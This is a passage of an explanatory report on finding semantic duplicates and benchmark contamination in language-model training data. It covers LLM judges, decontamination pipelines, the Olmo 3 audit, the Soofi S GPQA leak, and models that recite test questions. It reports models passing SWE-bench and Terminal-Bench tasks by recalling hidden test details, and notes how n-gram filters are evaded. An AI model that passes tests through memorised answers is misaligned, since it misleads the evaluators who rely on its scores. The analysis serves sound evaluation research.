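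Now suppose a search has raised the share of duplicates to 40%. Among 10,000 pairs, the same judge flags 3,200 of the 4,000 duplicates and 300 of the other 6,000. About 91% of its flags are correct, although the judge is no better than before.

A search can raise the share of duplicates this much, but it doesn't always. In the sample that Spiesberger and colleagues checked, 60% to 85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, but almost none at the low end of the similarity range were. Retrieving a fixed number of neighbours for each prompt gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose each of the 100,000 prompts has exactly one duplicate, which makes 50,000 duplicate pairs. If the search returns 20 neighbours per prompt, there are 2 million candidates, and only 2.5% of them are duplicates even if the search finds every one. The judge would flag 40,000 real duplicates and 97,500 false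 ones. With two neighbours per prompt, there would be at most 200,000 candidates, and at least 84% of the flagged pairs would be real duplicates if the search still found every one.

Two things make real results worse than these calculated ones. The judge can't recover a duplicate that the search missed, so if the search finds 90% of duplicates and the judge recognises 80% of those, the pipeline finds 72%. The judge's false-positive rate also probably rises after a search, because the search has already removed the pairs that are obviously not duplicates. If the judge wrongly flags 20% of the remaining non-duplicates instead of 5%, the share of correct flags in the 40% example falls from 91% to 73%. An error rate measured on random pairs, like those in the 2023 test, is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will do on the pairs a search returns.

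### What developers did in 2026

Developers still find duplicates in pre-training data mostly by looking for shared wording. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-stage process for deduplicating the training data of Beam, a large open-weight model. The process starts with hashing and MinHash. The third stage computes *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. When two documents are close enough, the pipeline keeps the one from the preferred source or of higher quality. The developers accept some false positives in exchange for speed, and they sometimes skip the edit-distance check for very long documents or highly repetitive groups.

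No language model takes part, and edit distance, like Jaccard similarity, puts the lunar-year question closer to the leap-year one than the paraphrase is.

To keep test items out of the training data, the Beam pipeline removes any training document that contains at least 30% of a test item's distinct 13-grams, or runs of 13 tokens (words or parts of words). The percentage is based on the test item alone so that the rule can catch a short item inside a long document. For example, a 10,000-token web page that contains a full 100-token test question is removed because it has all 88 of the question's 13-grams, even though the Jaccard similarity of the two texts (the share of their combined distinct 13-grams that appear in both) is below 1%.

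The rule is easy to evade, even by accident. Changing one token can stop 13 of the 13-grams from matching, so replacing five well-spaced words with synonyms leaves only 23 of the 88 matching, or 26%, which is under the limit. A question as short as "How many days are in a leap year?" has fewer than 13 tokens, so it contains no 13-grams to match.

To find duplicates in data for later training, Reflection AI compared runs of seven characters. It used a Jaccard similarity threshold of 0.95 between training items and 0.80 if either item belonged to a test. Reflection AI acknowledges that this method can miss paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents.

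Matching on wording can also produce false alarms. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon screened about 9 million fine-tuning examples for overlap with benchmarks. For most benchmarks, the team took about 20 eight-word phrases from each test item and flagged any training example that contained at least half of them. This produced 11,874 matches with SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. All of them came from generic test code in a single task, such as setup code that many programs share. The team inspected the matches because there were so many, and kept the examples. Automatic deletion would have removed almost three times as many examples as the 4,187 that the team removed in total.

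Matching on shared words can also wrongly flag multiple-choice questions as duplicates. Yang and colleagues give an example of two different group theory questions that match on ten consecutive words because they share the answer options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". A language model judge that reads both questions should be able to dismiss such a match, and so could a person who looks at a few examples.

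Chang and colleagues added an embedding search for mathematics and knowledge tests, which they considered most prone to leaks. Checking every eight-word phrase confirmed 26 contaminated pairs. The embedding search then found another 42, for a total of 68, even though many of the 68 were copied or lightly reformatted problems. Finally, people checked the candidates by hand, a job that a model judge does elsewhere. Manual checking is practical for a few hundred candidates but not for 2 million.

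CuratorKIT finds duplicates using hashing, MinHash and embeddings. The default threshold for MinHash is 0.85, and an example setting for embeddings is 0.92. Bhattacharjee and colleagues state that this process doesn't call a language model. The library keeps its embedding index between runs, so it can also reject a new item that closely resembles one accepted in an earlier run.

In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) also added embeddings after finding that MinHash missed paraphrases among the factual claims they were preparing to train a fact-checking model. Within the training data, they removed a claim if its cosine similarity to one they had kept was at least 0.70. Comparing each claim with a kept one prevented long chains of matches.

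Roy Dipta and colleagues, however, required a cosine similarity of 0.90 to remove a training claim that resembled a test claim. A training claim could therefore stay if its similarity to a test claim was 0.8, even though the same similarity to another training claim was enough to remove it. Reflection AI did the opposite and loosened its threshold for test items, which seems safer for protecting a test.

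Two of these projects use language models. For competitive programming, Reflection AI first checks wording and searches embeddings for possible paraphrases. It then uses a language model to help assess whether a training solution would solve a test problem "with only mechanical changes", which is a much more precise instruction than "flag duplicates".

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, used a judge to keep equivalent prompts rather than remove them. They had a model paraphrase prompts to add variety to the training data for a set of safety classifiers for Southeast Asian languages. A second model, the "semantic validator", answered yes or no to whether each paraphrase was equivalent to the original, and the pipeline kept only those that received a yes. This task is easier than searching for duplicates because most pairs should be equivalent. If 90% of the pairs were, about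 99% of the imaginary judge's yes answers would be right.

Tasawong and colleagues want the validator to keep paraphrases that have the same intent and no change that could affect whether a prompt is safe, but they instruct it only to judge whether the two prompts are "semantically equivalent". The instructions do not mention safety, although a small change of wording can turn a request about one's own locked car into one about a stranger's.

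In the step that the SEA-Guard paper calls deduplication, a simple program predicts from a prompt's words, ignoring their order, whether the prompt is safe or harmful. The pipeline then removes the examples that the program classifies correctly with the most confidence, which cut the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language. This reduces repetitive patterns, such as harmful prompts that all begin with a command. But the step uses no judge and doesn't compare pairs of prompts, so two paraphrases can both survive if their words reveal little about whether they are harmful.

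| Pipeline | Methods | Final decision | Language model as judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, pre-training | Hashing, MinHash, edit distance, shared 13-grams | Fixed thresholds | No |
| Beam, competitive programming | Shared wording, embeddings | Review with a language model | Yes |
| CuratorKIT | Hashing, MinHash, embeddings | Fixed thresholds | No |
| FOLD | MinHash signatures in a graph | Fixed threshold | No |
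| Rufus-Air | Shared phrases, embeddings | Thresholds, with people checking some matches | No |
| DECOMPOSERL | MinHash, embeddings | Fixed thresholds | No |
| SEA-Guard, paraphrase check | None before the judge | Yes or no from a model | Yes, to keep paraphrases |
| SEA-Guard, deduplication | Word statistics | Confidence ranking | No |

The embedding models in these pipelines are often built from language models, but they output numbers instead of judgments, and developers can't give them instructions. A developer can tell a language model judge to count translations as duplicates or to treat prompts with different purposes as different, but can only adjust the similarity threshold when using embeddings.

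### How far to trust a verdict

Few researchers have compared language-model judges of duplicates with human labels on realistic candidate pairs. The main exception is the audit by Spiesberger and colleagues, whose judge recognised nearly all equivalent pairs but missed more of the pairs in which one task contains the other. Most other evidence comes from tasks similar to duplicate detection.

One such task is deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared the 4-billion- and 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 as judges. Their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average, which suggests that the smaller model may be good enough. But the smaller model was usually more conservative, especially about less obvious rewordings. Earlier steps are most likely to miss these duplicates, so the judge matters most there, and the difference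 in accuracy could be larger than the average.

The order of a pair can also change the verdict. If duplicates are items with the same meaning, then B duplicates A whenever A duplicates B, and a judge should give the same answer in either order. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested this for contradiction, which is also symmetric. It swapped the two sentences and found that 49 of 495 contradiction verdicts, about 10%, did not hold in both directions. (The paper also gives the total as 5 × 93, or 465, which barely changes the rate.) Human annotators in an earlier study had done worse. Nobody seems to have published the same test for duplicate prompts, although it needs no human labels and only doubles the number of verdicts. The test would not suit a one-way definition of a duplicate, under which the correct answer can depend on the order.

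The wording of the instructions also affects a judge's verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had judges score the same answers under differently worded instructions with similar meanings, and found that the scores were not very consistent. *JudgeSense* (2026) provides a benchmark for this problem, built from human-labelled data on factual accuracy, relevance, coherence and preference. It argues that a judge whose verdict depends on the phrasing is unusable as a measuring instrument, however accurate it is on average. That seems too strict for duplicates, because a judge whose verdicts change only on borderline pairs can still clean a training set. Its count of duplicates, however, should be reported with the range obtained from several wordings.

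One response is to use more than one judge. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which tests whether models answer paraphrased questions consistently, checked its paraphrases with human annotators and language models. A stricter version used models such as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 and kept a paraphrase only if all the judges agreed. The main findings held. However, two models from one company may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

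The best way to combine verdicts depends on whether missed duplicates or false matches do more harm. Suppose two judges each have 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. Counting a pair as a duplicate only when both judges flag it lowers recall to 64% and the false-positive rate to 0.25%. Counting it when at least one does raises recall to 96% and the false-positive rate to nearly 10%. Requiring both flags suits deletions from a small test, while one flag is usually enough for removing test questions from a large training set.

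## Rephrased test questions in training data

Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot check how many test questions it contains. The Allen Institute for AI published the data behind its Olmo 3 models, and Spiesberger and colleagues searched it for rephrased questions from well-known benchmarks. They then trained models on such questions to measure how much scores rise. The search is strong evidence that rephrased questions get past ordinary filters, but the training experiments are harder to interpret.

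### The search

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded a random 1% of the pre-training text and all the data that its developers used to turn Olmo 3 into a chatbot. They compared this text with four benchmarks:

- MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, such as computing the volume of a sphere
- CodeForces, a set of much harder problems from programming competitions
- MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries with two suspects each
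- ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from clues

For MuSR, the closest training text had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and the researchers found no similar puzzles when they read the matches. For ZebraLogic, they found that the data for the last stage of training contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions. Olmo's ZebraLogic score, which its developers had reported, rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. The developers have since fixed the error, which a simple search for exact copies would have caught.

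Identifying duplicates of problems from the two programming benchmarks required a language model as judge. For each problem, the researchers took matches from each of five training datasets, either the closest 100 or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%. Gemini 3 Flash labelled each pair using the one-way definition, which also counts a more general training task as a duplicate. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, reviewed the pairs that Flash had flagged.

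Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, and so did 75.9% of CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one.

### How far to trust the counts

To check the judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. It missed more of the pairs in which the training task was more general than the test task (30.4% for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP). It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. Because misses outnumbered false flags, the researchers treat their results as lower bounds.

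That reasoning is weak for the CodeForces figure. With 100 matches from each of five datasets, every problem has 500 chances to produce a false match. If the two judges together wrongly passed only 0.5% of pairs, they would find an average of 2.5 duplicates per problem even if the data contained none, and over 90% of problems would have at least one. The search confirmed 1,150 CodeForces pairs, which is also about 2.5 per problem. A check on 190 pairs is too small to distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from zero.

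The results for the closest matches are more reliable. The single closest match was a duplicate for 28.4% of CodeForces problems, and false matches at that error rate would explain only two or three percentage points of this figure. The true share could still be above 76%, because the researchers searched so little of the pre-training text. False matches are not a serious worry for MBPP, because the closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of problems, and 40% of the pairs drawn at random from the closest 0.1% were also duplicates.

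The counts also depend on a broad definition. When a language model sorted the confirmed pairs by type, only about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the sampled MBPP pairs restated the test problem in similar words, another human language or another programming language. In the largest group, 63% for CodeForces and 43% for MBPP, the two problems were different but could be solved with the same algorithm.

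One MBPP exercise, for example, asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The judge matched it with a training exercise that asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the MBPP exercise into the training exercise, but a programmer who has solved the training exercise still has to notice this. Practising on the training exercise is therefore arguably not the same as having seen the test question.

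Many MBPP tasks are also so basic that any large collection of code will contain them. For example, a C++ function for the volume of a sphere is a fair match for the MBPP exercise, but it doesn't suggest that anyone copied the test. Such matches make a good MBPP score poor evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

### Why ordinary filters missed them

The researchers ran several published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs. No single method would have removed more than 6.5% of them.

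| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's method (shared runs of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's method (shared 13-grams) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full method | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full method | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with shared 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison somewhat understates how well the filters work. Olmo's developers had already removed overlaps from the data, so the duplicates that are easiest to catch were presumably gone before the search began. A filter also shouldn't be expected to match two different problems just because they share an algorithm. But the filters would still have missed most of the plain restatements, which make up 30% of the sampled MBPP pairs, since all the filters combined caught 0.57%.

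Other developers probably do little better. Spiesberger and colleagues looked up the methods disclosed for nine models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers named relies on finding copied text. The Gemini 2.5 report mentions filtering by meaning but gives no details.

Smaller open models might be cheaper judges. The researchers trained two on the Gemini judge's labels. The one for MBPP found 89% of the duplicates in a validation set, and 98% of its flags matched Gemini's labels. But a quarter of that set were duplicates, far more than in real training data, so this judge would still need an embedding search to select candidates first.

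### Training on the duplicates

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the *seen* items, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. If the model had just memorised answers, its scores should improve only on the seen half. They also gave it a related test for each benchmark to see whether any improvement carried over.

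Language models and simple programs produced the duplicates. Each MuSR mystery comes from a diagram of clues, so the researchers generated a new story from the same diagram, sometimes after changing clues that did not affect the answer. They reworded the ZebraLogic puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced one category with another, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 reworded the exercises and wrote different working solutions. It also wrote out the reasoning for Olmo to learn from.

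The table gives scores in percent. The related test for MuSR is TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. For ZebraLogic it is ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and for MBPP it is HumanEval.

| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
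| ZebraLogic | None | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0 to 39.2 | 28.4 to 36.8 | 49.3 to 50.7 |
| MBPP | None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Scores rose by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR but stayed flat on the related test. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern *shallow generalization*, in which the model improves on questions it hasn't seen, but only within the same benchmark.

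Duplication is an odd explanation for the gain on the unseen half, because the training data contained no duplicates of those questions. Olmo had instead trained on other mysteries of the same kind, with good worked answers. New mysteries from the same generator might have helped just as much, but the experiment did not test that. In the closest comparison, Olmo was trained on the training texts whose embeddings were most similar to MuSR's, and its score barely changed. But the search had found nothing like a MuSR mystery among those texts, so that run shows only that unrelated text doesn't help.

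The quality of the worked answers also mattered. Olmo reached about 82% when GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning, compared with 86% or 87% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote it. Spiesberger and colleagues mention that other researchers have studied a similar effect, called "training on the test task". That term seems to describe the MuSR result better than contamination by duplicates does.

The claim that the gains stay within a benchmark depends on three related tests, two of which provide weak evidence. Olmo started at 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to register a modest improvement in reasoning. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice on logic grids to help with those. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

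HumanEval is the most similar of the three to MBPP, since it also consists of short Python problems. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP did raise the HumanEval score, by 11.7 points, more than the gain on either half of MBPP. The new solutions had a comment explaining every line, which may have taught Olmo to program better. If so, part of the gain on MBPP reflects real ability.

The ZebraLogic results give the theory little support. Rewording the puzzles raised the score on the seen half by about two points and did not change the score on the unseen half. Combining all three kinds of change lowered both scores by more than eight points, perhaps because the altered puzzles and their worked answers differed too much from the originals. Exact copies helped, but Olmo had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic, so many of the "unseen" questions were not new to it.

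### A realistic dose

In those experiments, Olmo trained only on duplicates. A real training set contains far fewer, so Spiesberger and colleagues next used their estimate of the natural rate, 4 in 10,000. They based it on MBPP, for which 40% of the sampled matches in the closest 0.1% of the data were duplicates. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples each. The first model's examples were all ordinary. For the second, the researchers replaced 500 of them with rephrased MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 seen items. For the third, they used exact copies instead of rephrased ones.

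The table shows scores in percent on the unseen half, before training and after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Before | Clean data | Rephrased mysteries | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

All three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen items when their training data included the rephrased mysteries than when it was clean, and each difference was statistically significant.

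The Olmo result is the least convincing, because over half of the final gap comes from the clean model getting worse. After five passes, the clean model was slightly ahead, with 57.4% against 56.5%. Its score then fell by more than six points, while the contaminated model's rose by about six. The contaminated model finished only five points above the clean model's score after five passes. Neither Qwen model has this problem, since their clean versions kept improving.

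Before training, Olmo and Qwen3 scored about 50% on mysteries with two suspects, roughly what guessing would give, so the 500 worked mysteries may have mainly taught them how to approach such questions at all. Qwen3 also improved modestly on TrueDetective, so some of what it learned applied beyond MuSR.

The rate of duplicates in this experiment is probably higher than it would be for most benchmarks in practice. If each of MBPP's 257 test tasks had duplicates at a rate of 4 in 10,000, the duplicates would make up a tenth of the training data, unless many texts duplicated several tasks at once. The rate also comes from the easiest of the four benchmarks. The search confirmed only a few duplicates for each CodeForces problem and none for MuSR, the benchmark used in this experiment. Because the researchers duplicated 125 mysteries at the same time, 5% of the training examples were murder mysteries,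 and that 5% is the relevant rate for the unseen half.

Together, the experiments show that a modest amount of training on one kind of question can raise a benchmark score considerably. They provide much weaker evidence that the training questions have to be duplicates of test questions. This makes a test harder to protect, because even a perfect duplicate filter would leave other questions of the same kind in the data.

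### The Soofi S incident

Some developers supply this kind of practice on purpose. Soofi S is an open German and English model from a consortium of German research institutes and companies, released in July 2026. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that its training data included QA-base, a collection of paraphrased questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 had used similar material. Benchmarks often have separate portions, or *splits*, for training and testing, and training a model on the training split is generally accepted.

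QA-base also contained paraphrased test questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. GPQA has no training split, but its only split has the default label "train" on Hugging Face, the site that hosts it. The consortium's program chose splits by label, so it took the whole test, including GPQA-Diamond, the subset developers most often report.

The team did not notice the contamination during training. Over the phase that included QA-base, the GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. This gain of 11.1 points looked normal beside gains of 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 points on the science and technology part of MMLU. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data in this phase, and the GPQA items were a fraction of that. Droste and colleagues conclude that this kind of contamination can produce a progress curve that looks the same as one for real improvement.

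A comparison with another model would have been more informative. Before the correction, Soofi S led Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*. It led by 1.1 points on the science part of MMLU and trailed by 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder general test. This difference suggests that the paraphrases inflated the GPQA score, but doesn't prove it. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a gap of several points can arise by chance, and Soofi S also had a large lead on one maths test that the error did not affect.

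Outsiders found the problem by reading the data, which the consortium had published. By 24 July, less than two weeks after the first news reports on the model, the team had confirmed the error, removed the GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison. The rankings didn't change. A wider check showed that the program had taken in test questions from three more benchmarks for the same reason, though the team had not reported scores on any of them.

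The Decoder also reports that Ellamind, a company in the consortium, tested the model on questions it had kept private and confirmed the results. That is reassuring about the model as a whole, but the test was not independent because Ellamind helped build the model.

Droste and colleagues describe the GPQA items as "machine-generated" paraphrases and the German versions as machine-translated, without naming the model or program responsible. The paraphrasing was meant only to vary the practice questions, but it also made the leak harder to detect. An ordinary search for shared wording would have found the GPQA questions if the pipeline had copied them unchanged.

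The team has made two changes to prevent a repeat. To address the cause, it changed its program to accept only splits on a list that the team checks against each benchmark's original publication, instead of relying on labels. It also screens the final training data for n-grams shared with its tests. This screen would miss most translations and would probably catch few paraphrases, since matching on shared 13-grams found few of the duplicates in the Olmo 3 search. It might catch some GPQA paraphrases that keep a long formula or chemical name, but Droste and colleagues do not say that it can find paraphrases in general.

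A language model judge would suit this job and would be cheap. QA-base contains about 3.3 billion tokens, which the hardware used in the Olmo audit could embed in a few hours. Comparing each of GPQA's 448 questions with its 20 closest matches would take fewer than 9,000 verdicts, which would cost less than a dollar at a hundredth of a cent each. The search would need a multilingual embedding model to find the German versions.

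### Models that recite the test

When the training data is private, researchers can only look for traces of test questions in the model. The clearest trace is the model writing out test questions that were not in its prompt.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked for leaked test questions in four base models, which are models that have been pre-trained but not turned into chatbots. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to produce other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. One reproduced a HumanEval problem, including the original's misspelling "examble". A question counted as leaked only if the model wrote out all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer.

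Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 80.1% of the maths benchmark GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base reproduced under 10%. All four also reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but this is weak evidence of leakage. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model can often work out the second from the first.

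Qin and colleagues showed how much the leaks might matter by calculating an *Anti-Hack score*, which counts every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. MiMo's average fell by 5.0 points, and the other two fell by 1.5 and 1.3.

The adjusted score penalises leaked questions harshly and doesn't estimate ability, because a model might have solved them anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.7%, but only six of the 164 problems had not leaked, and it solved all six. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that it answered about 86% of the unleaked questions correctly, against 91% of the full test. The adjusted score cannot show whether it had memorised some of the unleaked questions too, without reciting them, or is good at arithmetic.

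This test would miss paraphrases. A model trained on reworded GPQA questions, as Soofi S was, might recite the reworded versions, but Qin and colleagues count only the original text as a leak. A leak rate of zero therefore does not mean that the training data was free of test questions, reworded or not.

Memorisation can also occur in agents, which carry out longer tasks such as fixing software. In one task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, the agent has to write a harmony in the style of Bach, which hidden tests then grade. When Qin and colleagues asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although none of them appear in the task. Using a language model as the judge, they found apparent hidden rules of this kind in Kimi K3.1 Pro's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. A judge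 can mistake a good guess for memorisation, though four exact ranges are hard to guess.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used language models to test whether other models had memorised answers to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs that had become a standard test of programming ability. GPT-5 received a problem and its official solution, then questioned another model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge rated how much specific information the other model revealed. Because GPT-5 had the solution, a second judge checked that it had not given too much away, and people reviewed the strongest cases.

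The three models questioned were versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID. This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI does not report how many.

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was faulty grading. Its engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve reliably, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected correct repairs. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no prior knowledge of the benchmark would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score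 at the time was 80.9%.

The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires an unstated function name, a model that remembers the official fix can pass while a better programmer fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting called "edit_only" and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The hidden tests required that setting, though the problem description did not.

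OpenAI recommends protecting published tests with passwords and *canary strings*. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in its files so that developers can find and remove any training file that contains it. This works only while the string stays with the questions. Someone who copies a question to a forum will usually leave out the string, and so will a program that extracts the questions and has a language model reword them.

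## Choosing test prompts: repetition, coverage and sample size

A test can mislead even if none of its questions have leaked, because its prompts may repeat each other. Repeats give some tasks more weight in the average and make the score look more precise than it is. But deleting them isn't always right, since repetition in users' requests reflects what people often ask.

### How many prompts a test really has

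The usual measure of a score's precision is its *standard error*, which is roughly how far the score typically falls from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* unrelated prompts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If it passes 70% of 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so its true pass rate is probably between 67% and 73%.

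Now suppose that the 1,000 prompts are really 200 tasks, each in five different wordings. A model that fails one version of a task will probably fail the others, so the fifth version adds little information. The *effective sample size* is the number of unrelated prompts that would give the same precision:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the model's results on two prompts from the same group. If the model always passes or fails a whole group together, ρ is 1 and the test is as precise as one with 200 independent prompts. If results within a group are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the test has the full precision of 1,000 independent prompts. With ρ at 0.6, the equivalent number is 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 294. The standard error is then 2.7 points instead of 1.4, and the probable range widens to 65–75%.

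More rewordings of each task would hardly help. With 50 versions of each task, the developer would have 10,000 prompts but an effective sample size of 329, and no number of versions could raise it above 333. Doubling the number of tasks to 400, with five versions of each, would raise the effective sample size to 588.

In practice, groups differ in size and nobody knows ρ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which a developer can compute from the results alone. A program first subtracts the average score from each prompt's score. For every pair of prompts in the same group, it multiplies the two differences. It then doubles the sum of these products, divides by *n*², and adds the square of the ordinary standard error. The square root of the result is the clustered standard error, which is larger if the model tends to do unusually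 well or badly on whole groups. When all groups are the same size, the result is essentially the same as the formula above.

The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The test's 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones would. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10.

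MGSM has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, and its ratio was 1.88. That implies a correlation of only about 0.28 between versions of the same question, presumably because a model often solves a problem in one language but not in another. Two prompts can therefore be semantic duplicates and still provide mostly separate evidence. A developer who deleted nine of the ten versions would lose much of that evidence, as well as the ability to compare languages.

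To compare two models on the same test, Miller recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each question, then computing a clustered standard error from those differences. Taking differences cancels out much of the question difficulty that the models share. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference compared with treating the scores as independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that implements these methods for language model tests, acknowledges that they are old. Its contribution is to make them easy to apply to a table of test results.

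### Whether to remove the repeats

The case for removing repeats is strongest when they come from a template. Many safety tests use *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's rules. One jailbreak template can wrap hundreds of different requests, so a filter might score well by recognising the template and little else.

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) pooled harmful prompts from seven public sources to test whether models write unsafe content in their reasoning. They removed near-duplicates with MinHash, then split the rest into a main pool of 41,000 prompts and a held-out test of 2,000. Doing this before the split made it less likely that a held-out prompt had a near-copy in the main pool, which they also used to develop a safety method. But MinHash could discard a distinct request that shares a long template with another.

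Arena, formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena, is a website where people enter prompts and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Its April 2025 study, *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, covered 355,575 comparisons and found that about 70% to 80% of prompts were new in the long run. The study counted a prompt as a repeat if its similarity to an earlier one was at least 0.7. Variants of "hi" in different languages made up 2.1% of prompts. Other repeats were prompts that people use to test models and prompts that one user had entered several times in a row.

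Removing such repeats changes what the average estimates. Suppose 400 of 1,000 requests are versions of one question, which a model answers well 95% of the time, and it answers 60% of the other 600 well. Its average over all requests is 74%. If the developer keeps only one version of the common question, the average falls to about 60%. The higher figure estimates how often a user gets a good answer, and the lower one what share of the different kinds of request the model can handle.

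The number of people who repeat a prompt also matters, because 400 copies from one person are mostly evidence of that person's interests rather than of wider demand. Arena removes the repeated greetings when it calculates rankings. That seems sensible for comparing models, since a reply to "hi" reveals little about ability, but it means the rankings are based on a slightly different mix of prompts from the one people typed.

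A developer who has grouped the repeats can treat them in several ways:

| Method | What the average estimates | Prompts to run | Harm from wrongly grouping two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, with clustered errors | Performance on prompts as collected | All | Usually a small error in the stated precision |
| Keep all, but give each group equal weight | Performance across distinct tasks | All | Both tasks count for too little |
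| Keep one prompt per group | Performance across distinct tasks | One per group | The test loses a task |
| Keep one per group, weighted by group size | Performance on prompts as collected | One per group | One task stands in for another |

Clustered standard errors correct only the estimated precision of a score. If half the prompts come from one template, that template still determines half the score. Giving each group of prompts equal weight can correct this imbalance without discarding any prompts, although it changes nothing if all groups are the same size.

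In the example with 200 tasks in five versions, keeping one version of each task saves money by cutting the number of prompts by 80%, but it raises the standard error from 2.7 points to 3.2. A developer who has the budget for 1,000 prompts would do better to replace the 800 repeats with new tasks, which would lower the standard error to 1.4 points.

Keeping only one prompt from a large group and weighting it by the group's size is risky. In the traffic example, a single prompt would represent 400 requests, and the score would change by 40 points depending on whether the model passed it. It is safer to keep several versions from a large group and record how many requests each represents.

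### BELLS-O

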